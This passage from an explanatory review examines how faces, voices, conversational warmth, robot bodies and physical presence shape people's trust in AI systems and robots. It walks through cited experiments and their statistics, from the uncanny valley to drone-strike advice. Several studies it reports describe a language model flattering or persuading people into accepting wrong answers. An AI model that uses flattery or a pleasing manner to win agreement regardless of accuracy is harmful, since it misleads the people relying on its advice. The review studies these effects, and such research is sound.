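The voice scored slightly higher than the virtual human on all three questions, but these are descriptive figures from ten people, without a statistical test. Each average combines twenty ratings, so the gap in trust is nine points in total. Two participants who disliked the virtual human and rated it two points lower in each conversation would account for nearly all of that gap.

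The general-purpose model also spoke through a different product depending on whether it had a face. It used ChatGPT's own voice mode when it had no face and virtual humans from the company Soul Machines when it had one. Participants might have preferred one product's voice or timing, regardless of its appearance.

The interviews are more informative than the averages because they show that people reacted in opposite ways to the same face. One participant found that a friendly face made talking easier. Another felt distressed when the virtual human showed a negative expression, and a third liked the voice alone because it let them imagine somebody trustworthy. Wen and colleagues noticed that younger participants tended to welcome the expressions and listening gestures, while older ones felt pressure or stigma. Younger people also responded better than older people to the doctor's photograph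 in the medical app. The interviews included only ten participants, none older than 45, so this age pattern is little more than a reason to run a larger study.

The participants rated emotional support, where few answers are clearly right or wrong. Their ratings therefore show what people with some expertise say about a face, but not whether the face would lead anyone to follow bad advice.

### The uncanny valley

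One possible reason for the mixed reactions is that some virtual humans look almost real. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like artificial figures more as the figures become more human-like, until they look almost human and start to seem eerie. Liking then drops sharply, and in his account it recovers only when people can hardly tell the figure from a real person. The drop is called the **uncanny valley** because it looks like a valley on a graph of liking against human likeness. Mori based the graph on personal experience and guesswork, without any data.

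Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think mismatched features, such as lifelike skin and a stiff mouth, disturb people. Others think people are disturbed because they struggle to tell whether the figure is a person or a machine. Another proposal is that people become more sensitive to flaws as a figure becomes more human-like, so eyes that seem acceptable in a cartoon would look wrong in a portrait.

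Two meta-analyses seem at first to disagree about whether the uncanny valley exists. The first, *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022), combined 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated robots on the Godspeed scales for anthropomorphism and likeability. Liking rose with human likeness at low and medium levels and then levelled off. Mara and colleagues found no drop, but they had almost no data on the very human-like robots for which Mori expected one. The median robot scored 2.61 out of 5 for human likeness, and hardly any scored above 3.5. A third of the ratings were of a single model, NAO, a small humanoid that is clearly a robot. Mara and colleagues say they can neither confirm nor reject the valley.

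Even the levelling-off is supported by little evidence, because it begins at around 4 out of 5 on the human-likeness scale and the most human-like robot in the data scored 4.14. Human likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in liking between groups of participants, so designers have plenty of other ways to make a robot likeable. For example, robots that communicated were more likeable than mute ones.

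In *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021) pooled 247 results from 72 studies of the uncanny valley effect. Unlike Mara and colleagues, who excluded avatars, they included computer-generated faces and characters. The average effect was large, with a Hedges' g of 1.01, meaning that people's reactions differed by about one standard deviation.

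The size of the effect depended on how the experimenters had made their figures. Distorting the features of a face produced the largest effect, at 1.46. That shows that people dislike faces that look wrong, but it doesn't quite show that a well-made avatar is worse than a cartoon. The effect was 0.99 when experimenters compared more and less realistic versions of a figure, which is the comparison closest to an avatar designer's choice. The two meta-analyses are compatible, because Mara and colleagues mostly studied robots that weren't human-like enough to fall into the uncanny valley, while Diel and colleagues collected studies in which experimenters had set out to provoke the strongest dislike.

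The uncanny valley mainly concerns how much people like an avatar, and only indirectly how competent they think it is. If the halo effect connects the two, making an avatar more realistic could lower trust by making it eerie, which may partly explain why studies of realism disagree. But an eerie face doesn't help people spot errors any more than a pleasant one does. If it made the bookkeeper less willing to accept any advice, she would follow fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

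### Stereotypes that come with a face

A designer who gives software a realistic human face usually also gives it an apparent sex, age and skin colour, intentionally or not. People can then react to these traits as well as to how human or pleasant the face is.

In a 2026 study, Mary Hausfeld of the University of Limerick and her co-authors had 189 people do office tasks in virtual reality with AI assistants. The assistants all ran on the same language model, but one appeared as a text chatbot, one as a desk robot, and two as human-like avatars, a man named Johan and a woman named Johanna. Participants could then give the assistant some money. *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that both human-like assistants received significantly more than the desk robot, but that Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan, with both men and women giving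 her less.

The gap may be larger than the reported 10.25%. Loupia (2026), in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d’argent en moins*, reports that 93 participants worked with Johan and 96 with Johanna, each with 4 Swiss francs to divide with the assistant, and that Johanna received 42 centimes less on average. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of Johan's pay, Johan would have received about 4.10 francs, more than there was to share. The percentage must therefore be roughly a share of the 4 francs. If Johan received half of the money, for example, Johanna received about 21% less than Johan.

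News reports also differ on trust. Euronews, in *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026), reported that people tend to trust male-presenting agents more. But the paper, in the passage Tilo quotes, found no significant difference between Johan and Johanna in trust or in credit for the work. Participants also said they didn't prefer an assistant of either sex. Questionnaires about trust or preference alone would therefore have missed the pay gap.

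Gender bias is the obvious explanation, but participants also rated Johanna as less human-like than Johan. People paid the human-like figures more than the desk robot, so they might have paid Johanna less only because she was a slightly less convincing human. Or they might have more readily seen the male figure as fully human, which would itself be a bias. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it used only one avatar of each sex. A study with several male and female avatars, matched for realism, would help.

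The payment measures real behaviour with real money, but it reflects generosity or a sense of what the assistant deserved rather than reliance. Participants chose the amount after the assistant had done its work, and they never had to decide whether to believe it.

Gender stereotypes can affect how people treat an AI even when it has no face. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The partners had labels, such as "AI" or "human" and "male" or "female". Participants exploited AI partners labelled female more than they exploited women, and distrusted AI partners labelled male more than they distrusted men. If one word can do this, the face in the pay study may have mattered mostly because it indicated a gender.

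In an experiment from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Lund University, about 220 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States took a short simulated job interview with an AI interviewer. TUM's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color* reports that applicants' perceptions varied with the avatar's gender and skin color.

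## Voices and conversational manner

A voice usually suggests an accent, a sex and a mood, which a line of text does not have. A bookkeeper who listens to her software's advice may therefore picture a particular kind of person giving it, even if the software has no face. Spoken advice is also harder to check, because it is over in seconds, while she can reread written advice and compare it with the receipt. A synthetic voice reads out a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, unless a designer makes it hesitate.

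People generally respond well to human-sounding voices. *Ick bin een Berlina* (Kühne, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people moved closer to a robot with a human-like voice than to one with a synthetic voice, and rated machines with human-like voices as more competent and credible. An emotional tone made robots more likeable, and a higher, female-sounding voice made a robot seem more attractive and socially competent. Synthetic speech can take more effort to follow, which can lead people to misplace their trust.

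*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) cites experiments in which people rated a person as more thoughtful and rational after hearing an interview than after reading the transcript. The researchers then tested whether a voice would have the same effect on how people rated a car.

### A self-driving car called Iris

Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and described what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris, was presented as female, and gave the explanations itself in a recorded human voice. The recordings followed the experimenter's script, so both self-driving groups got much the same information from a human voice, but the voice seemed to belong to the car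 only in the Iris group.

After a first drive of about six minutes, people answered questions about the car. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed the crash to be unavoidable, though one person, in the ordinary car, avoided it.

The researchers measured trust with eight questions, such as how willing people were to give up control to the car. They also treated calmness as a sign of trust, so they compared each driver's heart rate in the twenty seconds after the crash with their heart rate during an earlier resting period, and had 42 students rate how startled the drivers looked in the videos.

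| Average score | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, from the questions | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Trust, from calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The scores for trust and blame are standardised, so zero is roughly the average for all drivers. Iris scored reliably higher than the nameless self-driving car on overall trust, but the difference on the eight questions alone could be due to chance. The two crash measures made up a fifth of the overall score but accounted for nearly half of the difference between the two cars.

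Calmness is a doubtful measure of trust. Heart rate and startle were only weakly correlated (0.28). Drivers of the ordinary car, who had no automation to trust, were about as calm as those in the nameless self-driving car. People might also stay calmer in a crash simply because they have had a friendly voice for company.

Drivers looked away from the road for almost the same length of time in the two self-driving cars, and this was the measure closest to reliance. But hardly anyone looked away for long, so a real difference would have been hard to detect. No driver had to decide whether to take over from a car that was making a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the voice would have delayed a takeover.

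People blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the nameless car. The blame score combined the responsibility of the car, its designers and its manufacturer with the punishment they deserved. Waytz and colleagues had predicted this result, because people tend to excuse a competent driver who is hit by somebody else. The lower blame was reasonable, since the other vehicle was plainly at fault. The result doesn't show whether a voice would also reduce blame for a car's own mistakes.

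People liked Iris and the nameless car about equally, but thought Iris had greater mental abilities. That counts against the halo effect, which works through liking, and favours the idea that the voice made the car seem to have a mind. But the questions about mental abilities included how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route, which are close to questions about competence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the human-like cues raised judgements of competence than of how they did so. It also can't separate the effects of the voice, name and gender, because Iris had all three.

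### Standard German and Berlin dialect

A person's accent is a clue to where they come from. Listeners may also judge a robot by its accent, even though that accent reflects only a designer's choice. Kühne and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people took a dialect as a sign of lower intelligence and social class in human speakers.

In one experiment, 120 native German speakers watched a 31-second video of NAO, a small humanoid robot, describing a Picasso painting. The same man recorded the words in both standard German and the Berlin dialect, which many Germans associate with the working class. The researchers expected standard German to be rated higher, but the ratings were nearly the same. On seven-point scales, trust averaged 4.72 for standard German and 4.59 for the dialect, and competence averaged 3.83 and 3.78.

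Listeners who said they spoke the dialect well trusted the dialect-speaking robot more than other listeners did. Self-rated skill accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, gender, years in Berlin and the device used to watch the video. Self-rated skill did not predict how competent listeners thought the robot was.

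Skilled dialect speakers also rated the robot that spoke standard German as more competent, but only after the same adjustments. This fits poorly with the theory that people favour machines that resemble them, which Kühne and colleagues use to explain the trust result. Some of these links may be due to chance, since each robot had about sixty listeners and the study ran many separate tests. People who watched on a computer also trusted the standard speaker more than those on phones or tablets did, so such ratings can depend on things unrelated to the robot.

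Other studies of accents in the review had mixed results. A robot speaking the Franconian dialect seemed more competent to people who often spoke dialect themselves, while a local dialect did not affect acceptance of a hotel robot. Only a few of the studies measured behaviour. In one, Arabic speakers complied more with robots that spoke standard Arabic, though a dialect-speaking robot could gain more compliance by sounding knowledgeable and eloquent.

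The effect of a voice on trust may also depend on how well the system performs. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna et al., 2024) describes an investment game in which people entrusted more money to a system with a standard southern British accent than to ones with regional accents, but only when the system was paying good returns.

### Spoken and written answers

Cohn and colleagues tested whether hearing a voice changes what people think of a language model's answers. They had 2,165 adults in the United States ask what looked like a chatbot twenty prepared questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same written answers, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

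People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more human-like, though by less than one point on a scale with a maximum of 25. The voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall, whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere, or how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, though that risk depends more on the topic than on the system.

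The choice between "I" and "the system" had no overall effect. With "I", answers about medications seemed more accurate and less risky to rely on, while answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" might sound like an expert when the topic is medications and like somebody with an opinion when it is careers. They also note that people may have stopped reading an opening that appeared twenty times.

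This experiment measured only ratings. The text stayed on the screen, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a voice replaces writing, as on a telephone.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations, 1,530 people in all, using the same kinds of answers. The voice raised ratings of human likeness and accuracy in every generation alike, although younger people might be expected to care less about a voice because they grew up with talking machines. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, gave the system lower ratings for human likeness, trust and accuracy. The two experiments are so similar that they may share participants, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other.

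### Warmth and empathy in a chatbot's replies

A chatbot's choice of words alone can make it seem friendly or cold. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a language model's manner in more than 2,000 exchanges with 115 people, mostly students. For 58 people, the researchers instructed the model to show low, medium or high warmth and, separately, competence. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what somebody thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each person talked to the chatbot under all nine combinations of levels and rated it after each one.

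Warmth and cognitive empathy each improved all six main ratings, raising human likeness, trust, usefulness, similarity to the user and closeness, and lowering frustration. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human-like, more similar to the user and closer, but had no detectable effect on trust or usefulness. The table shows how much some of the ratings rose, on seven-point scales, when warmth or competence increased from its lowest level.

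| Rating | Warmth, to medium | Warmth, to high | Competence, to medium | Competence, to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | 1.02 | 1.31 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Trust | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.97 | 2.31 |
| Usefulness | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.56 | 3.02 |
| Perceived competence | 0.44 | 0.40 | 2.47 | 2.97 |
| Perceived warmth | 1.75 | 2.83 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

Most of the gain in trust came from raising warmth from the lowest level to medium. Going from medium to high made the chatbot seem much warmer but added almost nothing to trust. Making an already polite chatbot more effusive would therefore do little to increase trust.

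Competence also affected trust about four times as much as warmth did. The smaller effect of warmth on perceived competence looks like a halo effect, and competence had a larger one on perceived warmth. However, telling the model to be cold may also have made its answers less helpful, in which case people were partly noticing a real difference in competence.

The results for cognitive empathy have a similar problem. Raising it from low to high increased perceived competence by 0.80 points, but the chatbot's apparent understanding of the user's perspective by only 0.31. The instruction may have improved the chatbot's answers more than it added signs of empathy, and better answers would deserve more trust.

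Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders while talking to it. Participants found the chatbot more human-like and reported more trust. Like Kadambi and colleagues, the researchers collected ratings but did not test whether participants would accept a wrong answer.

### Agreeing with wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured whether a warm manner leads people to accept mistakes. In the study, 199 people were given six hard factual questions, each with four possible answers, and shown a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. The neutral version gave only the answer. The warm version reworded the same answer with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. Participants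 could check anything online.

People agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one. According to the statistical model, a person with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. For right answers, the equivalent figure was about 66%. Only the result for wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.030, versus 0.057 for right answers), but the two effects were almost the same size. The warm manner seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

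Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people answered correctly. As with the receipt software, though, that number can stay the same even when people accept more of the AI's wrong answers, because they also accept more of its right ones.

The neutral chatbot scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. Kadambi and colleagues found that the extra warmth hardly changed reported trust. Perhaps it affects people's behavior without changing the trust they report, but the result for wrong answers is one modest finding among many tests and needs to be replicated.

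Effects were much larger when people conversed with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability. A language model then argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident about. It persuaded the student 42% of the time in a text conversation, compared with 17% when it only displayed a line stating the wrong answer.

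The line gave no reasons, so the 25-point gap combines the effects of a conversational manner and of having arguments. A further experiment suggests that seeming human was not the main advantage. Jones and colleagues had either a language model or another participant argue with people by text, without telling them which it was. The model persuaded them 83% of the time, while human participants did so 65% of the time.

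Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. This doesn't prove that flattery worked, because an adviser may find it easier to compliment someone who is already starting to agree. Flattery is still a good example of a manner that only pleases, since telling the bookkeeper that her question is clever doesn't tell her whether the lunch is deductible.

An AI system with a pleasing manner could even give worse advice. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more although its advice was objectively worse. Kadambi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title states that training language models to be warm "makes them less reliable".

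### Manner that informs

A chatbot's manner is useful when it differs between right and wrong answers, as the informative voice pitch of the ship adviser did in Carter and colleagues' study. A language model reading receipts for a bookkeeper can do something similar in words by writing "I'm not sure" beside a faded one. If it writes this beside every receipt, the bookkeeper may reject good advice along with bad.

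*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Kim and colleagues tested such expressions of doubt on medical questions. The AI's wrong answers came with doubt expressed either in the first person or impersonally, and participants could also look things up elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues report that the expressions of doubt reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but that people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

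A language model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

Conversation can give people some information about whether an AI's answer is right. Jones and colleagues' experiment with 420 students included some who received no feedback on their answers. When the model disagreed with these students during the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. The bare line did no better when right (25%) than when wrong (32%). The comparison is exploratory, and different students met the right and the wrong advisers, but it suggests that true claims were easier to defend in discussion.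 Students still accepted wrong answers more often after a conversation than after the bare line.

People may sometimes notice when a chatbot's argument is bad. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. A designer who removed such contradictions to make the chatbot sound more competent would also remove a sign of error that people can notice without looking anything up.

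## Robot bodies and physical presence

Besides a face, a voice and a conversational manner, a robot can have a human shape and be in the same room as the person. Experimenters usually vary shape and presence separately, either by comparing robots that look more and less human or by comparing a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen.

### Pooled results for human-like robots

Studies of robots use different questionnaires, so a meta-analysis first converts each result into an effect size, which does not depend on the questionnaire's scale. The usual effect size for a difference between two groups is Cohen's *d*, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If a human-like robot scores 4.5 for trust, a plain one scores 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1, *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium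 and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.5, a random person who saw the human-like robot would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the plain one about 64% of the time. For a correlation, *r*, the usual benchmarks for small, medium and large are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

*A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 people. Human-like design had a medium positive effect overall, but no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance. So people may think better of a human-like robot without getting more done with it. As with the receipt software, though, people could be accepting more right advice and more wrong advice, leaving performance unchanged.

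*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) covers studies from 1996 to 2010 and groups the influences on trust into those from the robot, the person and the surroundings. It divides the robot's influence into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as human likeness, personality and how close the robot is.

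| Influence on trust | Correlation (*r*) | Difference in experiments (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 |

The top row covers every influence in the studies, not just the robot's appearance. In both columns, performance has a stronger link to trust than attributes do. The experimental evidence for this difference is weak, because only two studies varied performance, while eight varied attributes. The correlation of 0.34 for performance is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.72, almost the same as in the experiments. But the correlation of 0.03 for attributes is equivalent to a *d* of only about 0.06, which is lower than the experiments found. Attributes also include nearness and personality, so neither figure for them isolates the effect of looking human.

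Two military robots described in the same paper, neither of which looked like a person, fit the idea that performance matters more than appearance. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. Soldiers in Iraq never used an armed robot called SWORD in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

Nearly all of the studies measured trust by asking people once, after they had interacted with the robot. Hancock and colleagues warn that such answers don't always match what people do. They also found that the person's characteristics had almost no effect, but thought this might reflect a shortage of studies. A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), supports that explanation, since it identifies significant influences in all three categories, including the person.

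*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) pooled 44 effects on trust from 4,147 people. It separated the cues, which helps show what a human shape contributes by itself. Its definition of "social robot" also covers chatbots and voice assistants.

| Human-like cue | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | 0.13 |
| Face, such as eye gaze | 0.17 to 0.28 |
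| Language | 0.22 |
| Movement | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| All cues | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The averages are ranges because some studies reported only that a result was not significant. Xu and colleagues calculated each average once with those effects set to zero and once with them left out.

Appearance has the weakest link with trust, explaining little more than 1% of the variation. Movement explains between 4% and 10%, although its lead over language and facial cues could be due to chance. If the ranking holds, a designer who wants people to trust a robot would do better to improve its gestures than to give it a more human shape. Even these small figures may be too high, because where a study had several versions of a robot, Xu and colleagues compared the most human-like with the most machine-like, and those two differ more than the options most designers choose between.

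They also left out five articles that measured behaviour, such as how people divided resources, instead of asking about trust. Their results therefore cover only what people say. None of these pooled figures shows whether people overlook more of a robot's mistakes when it has a human shape.

### Children and human-like robots

In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) found tentative signs that children are less impressed by robots that resemble people. They pooled 20 studies of children aged 3 to 17 and separated trust in a robot's competence from social trust, such as believing that it will keep a secret. Some studies measured trust in competence by behaviour, for example by whether a child accepted the robot's name for an unfamiliar object.

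Stower and colleagues' results are weak evidence that human-likeness affects trust in a robot's competence in either direction, because the effect changes direction between two reasonable analyses of the same studies. When they analysed trust in competence alone, human-like robots had a slight advantage that could easily be due to chance (*d* = 0.17). When they analysed it together with social trust, human-like robots had a statistically significant disadvantage (*d* = −0.26).

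Their definition of "human-like" may explain part of the reversal. They counted a robot that made mistakes as more human-like than one that didn't, and in some studies the human-like condition was an actual human. In the analysis of competence alone, three results on robots that made mistakes showed a very large increase in trust (*d* = 1.80). The estimates for human-like behaviour, embodiment and real humans were all slightly negative, but not reliably so. The small overall advantage may therefore have come from the robots' mistakes rather than their shape or manner.

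The studies were also far too small. A typical one that compared separate groups had about 40 children, which gave it roughly an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size found. A reliable test would need more than 500 children per group. Most of the studies used humanoid robots, most often NAO, so they provide little evidence about differences between bodies.

Stower and colleagues suggest two reasons why the negative effect might be real. A human-like robot may raise expectations that it then fails to meet, or children may associate a mechanical look with mechanical intelligence. Both explanations assume that people infer a machine's abilities from its shape. The researchers also found that shorter sessions tended to go with more trust in the robot's competence, though this trend just missed statistical significance. The trend would fit the idea of disappointed expectations, because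 a longer session gives children more time to notice what the robot can't do.

### The same robot in the room and on a screen

Physical presence is easier to isolate in an experiment than human likeness, because an experimenter can show the same robot, saying the same words, in the room or on a screen. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments that made this comparison, with the displayed robots shown on ordinary screens or in virtual reality. It found no reliable difference between present and displayed robots in how human-like they seemed, how far people felt they were with another social being, or how engaged people were.

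Esterwood and colleagues conclude that displayed robots are a workable substitute in research. The evidence supports this fairly well for human likeness, with an average correlation of −0.01 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.15. The interval runs from −0.41 to 0.04 for engagement and from −0.41 to 0.16 for the sense of being with someone, so both include no difference and a rather large one. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so presence may matter for some tasks and not for others. The researchers didn't pool results on trust.

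Other reviews report more favourable results for physical robots. *The benefit of being physically present* (2015), a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when they were in the room with people than when they appeared on a screen. People also performed better with robots that were in the room. The survey counted the direction of the effects but did not average their sizes, so it does not show how much presence adds. Esterwood and colleagues describe a later meta-analysis by Roesler and others in which physical robots did better on objective measures, such as behaviour, but not on people's reports. For faces on screens, Yee and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis tended to show the opposite pattern, with more realistic faces raising ratings but not changing behaviour.

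In one of the best-known behavioural tests, reported in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge, Hart and Kim (2011) had people move books with the help of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases. But when it was in the room, they kept a greater distance from it and were more likely to carry out an unusual request. The request was to throw books into the trash (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*).

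The difference between the physically present robot and the one on video remained when Bainbridge and colleagues added three-dimensional information to make the robot's gestures clear, so it probably didn't arise because people found it harder to tell what the robot was pointing at on a flat screen.

The experiment shows that physical presence can change what people do, but it is less clear whether they trusted the robot's competence. A person might throw away a book because refusing somebody in the same room feels rude, or because they assume the researchers planned the request and don't mind losing the book. There was no right or wrong answer, so following the robot wasn't clearly an error. In an experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, following the robot often was an error.

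### A robot's advice on whether to fire a missile

The participants, 135 university students, each played the operator of an armed drone that visited twelve sites. At each site they saw eight aerial photographs, one at a time, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to say from memory whether it showed "enemy" or "ally" and rate how confident they were.

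Next the robot gave its own opinion. It agreed with the student at half of the sites and disagreed at the other half, in a fixed order that did not depend on the student's answer or the truth. The student answered again and gave a new confidence rating, the robot commented on the choice, and the student decided whether to fire. Students never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

To make students take the task seriously, Holbrook and colleagues showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a real drone strike. They also told the students that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing wasn't a safe choice. The robot said it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the final decision was the student's. It couldn't actually process images, but it turned its head towards them as if it were looking.

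Sixty-six students saw a life-sized humanoid robot standing two metres from their table, with moving arms and fingers and a face that changed expression. The other 69 saw a projection of the same robot at the same height, saying the same words and making the same gestures.

| | All participants |
|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% |
| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% |
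| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, after disagreement | 61.9% |
| Final answers that were right, after disagreement | 53.8% |

The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to these results. Students changed their minds about as readily for a projected figure as for a robot in the room. The comparison isn't very precise, because each group met only about 400 disagreements. A gap of up to seven percentage points could arise by chance, or an even larger one given that each student answered repeatedly. The experiment rules out a large effect of presence on this task, but not a modest one.

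### How selectively people gave way

A short calculation shows that people did slightly better than they would have by simply following the robot, although the fall from 72.1% to 53.8% might suggest that they always did what it said.

With only two possible answers, a robot that disagrees with a right answer must be wrong, and one that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Because the disagreements were random, about 72.1% of them should have fallen on right answers and 27.9% on wrong ones. Suppose students had reversed 58.3% of their answers without any regard to which were right. They would have kept 41.7% of their right answers and corrected 58.3% of their wrong ones:

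0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.463

If participants had given up right and wrong answers at the same rate, they would have been right 46.3% of the time. They were actually right 53.8% of the time, so they must have given up wrong answers more readily than right ones, which Holbrook and colleagues' own analysis confirms. The switching rates that fit both the number of reversals and the final accuracy are about 72% for wrong answers and 53% for right ones.

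Students followed 53% of the robot's wrong advice and rejected 28% of its right advice when it disagreed with them. This gives a *d*-prime of about 0.5, much closer to Omar's zero than to Ruth's 2.0 in the receipt example. Their limited ability to tell right advice from wrong probably came from their own memory, not from anything about the robot. Students who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

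The loss of 18 points applies only to the sites where the robot disagreed with the students. When it agreed, they nearly always kept their answer, so their accuracy stayed at about 72%. Across all twelve sites, their final answers were right about 63% of the time, nine points lower than if they had ignored the robot.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which fits the usual definition because the advice was worthless. They suggest that students might have concluded that a robot that disagreed half the time was faulty, but that seems a lot to ask. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with these students at about four of the twelve sites, and the useless one disagreed at six. A student unsure of their own memory could easily have blamed the two extra disagreements on their own mistakes. The students' error was to assume, with no track record, that a machine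 that claimed to process images was better at it than they were.

### Talking machines without a human shape

The human shape could explain why even a projected humanoid has so much influence. Holbrook and colleagues tested this online with 423 adults in the United States, using three versions of the adviser. The first was the same projected humanoid. The second was a motionless, camera-equipped device that spoke in the same voice and responded to people's choices in the same words. The third was the same device, but it spoke only to explain the task, then showed its opinion in a text box and didn't react to people's choices.

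| Version | Answers reversed when it disagreed | Rated human likeness (1–5) | Rated intelligence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Talking device | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Device with text box | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

The talking device, which had no face or limbs, influenced people as much as the humanoid did, and people rated the two as about equally human-like. Most of the effect that one might have credited to the humanoid's body seems to have come from conversation. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' ranking, in which language came well ahead of appearance.

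Both talking versions had a statistically significant advantage over the text box, but it was only three or four percentage points, and there is reason to doubt it. The significant result is for how much more often people reversed an answer after the machine disagreed than after it agreed. There were more than 800 disagreements with each version, and a gap of four or five points between groups of that size could be chance. Part of the significant result may therefore come from the rare cases, about 2% of agreements, in which people changed an answer that the machine had agreed with.

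Whether or not the difference of a few points is real, people reversed their answer nearly two-thirds of the time in response to a box of text. Taking away the robot's head, arms, gestures and conversation would therefore remove very little of its influence. The experiment can't show what would happen with no human-like cues, because the device with the text box had begun by talking.

The accuracy figures from this experiment should be treated with care because, unlike those for the students, they do not reconcile. People were right 65.0% of the time at first and 41.3% of the time after the machine disagreed. If they had reversed 67.3% of their answers indiscriminately, they would have been right 44.8% of the time. The lower reported figure would mean that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. The figures could fit together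 only if people's first answers were right more than 75% of the time at the sites where the machine disagreed, ten points above their average.

### Seeming intelligent and being followed

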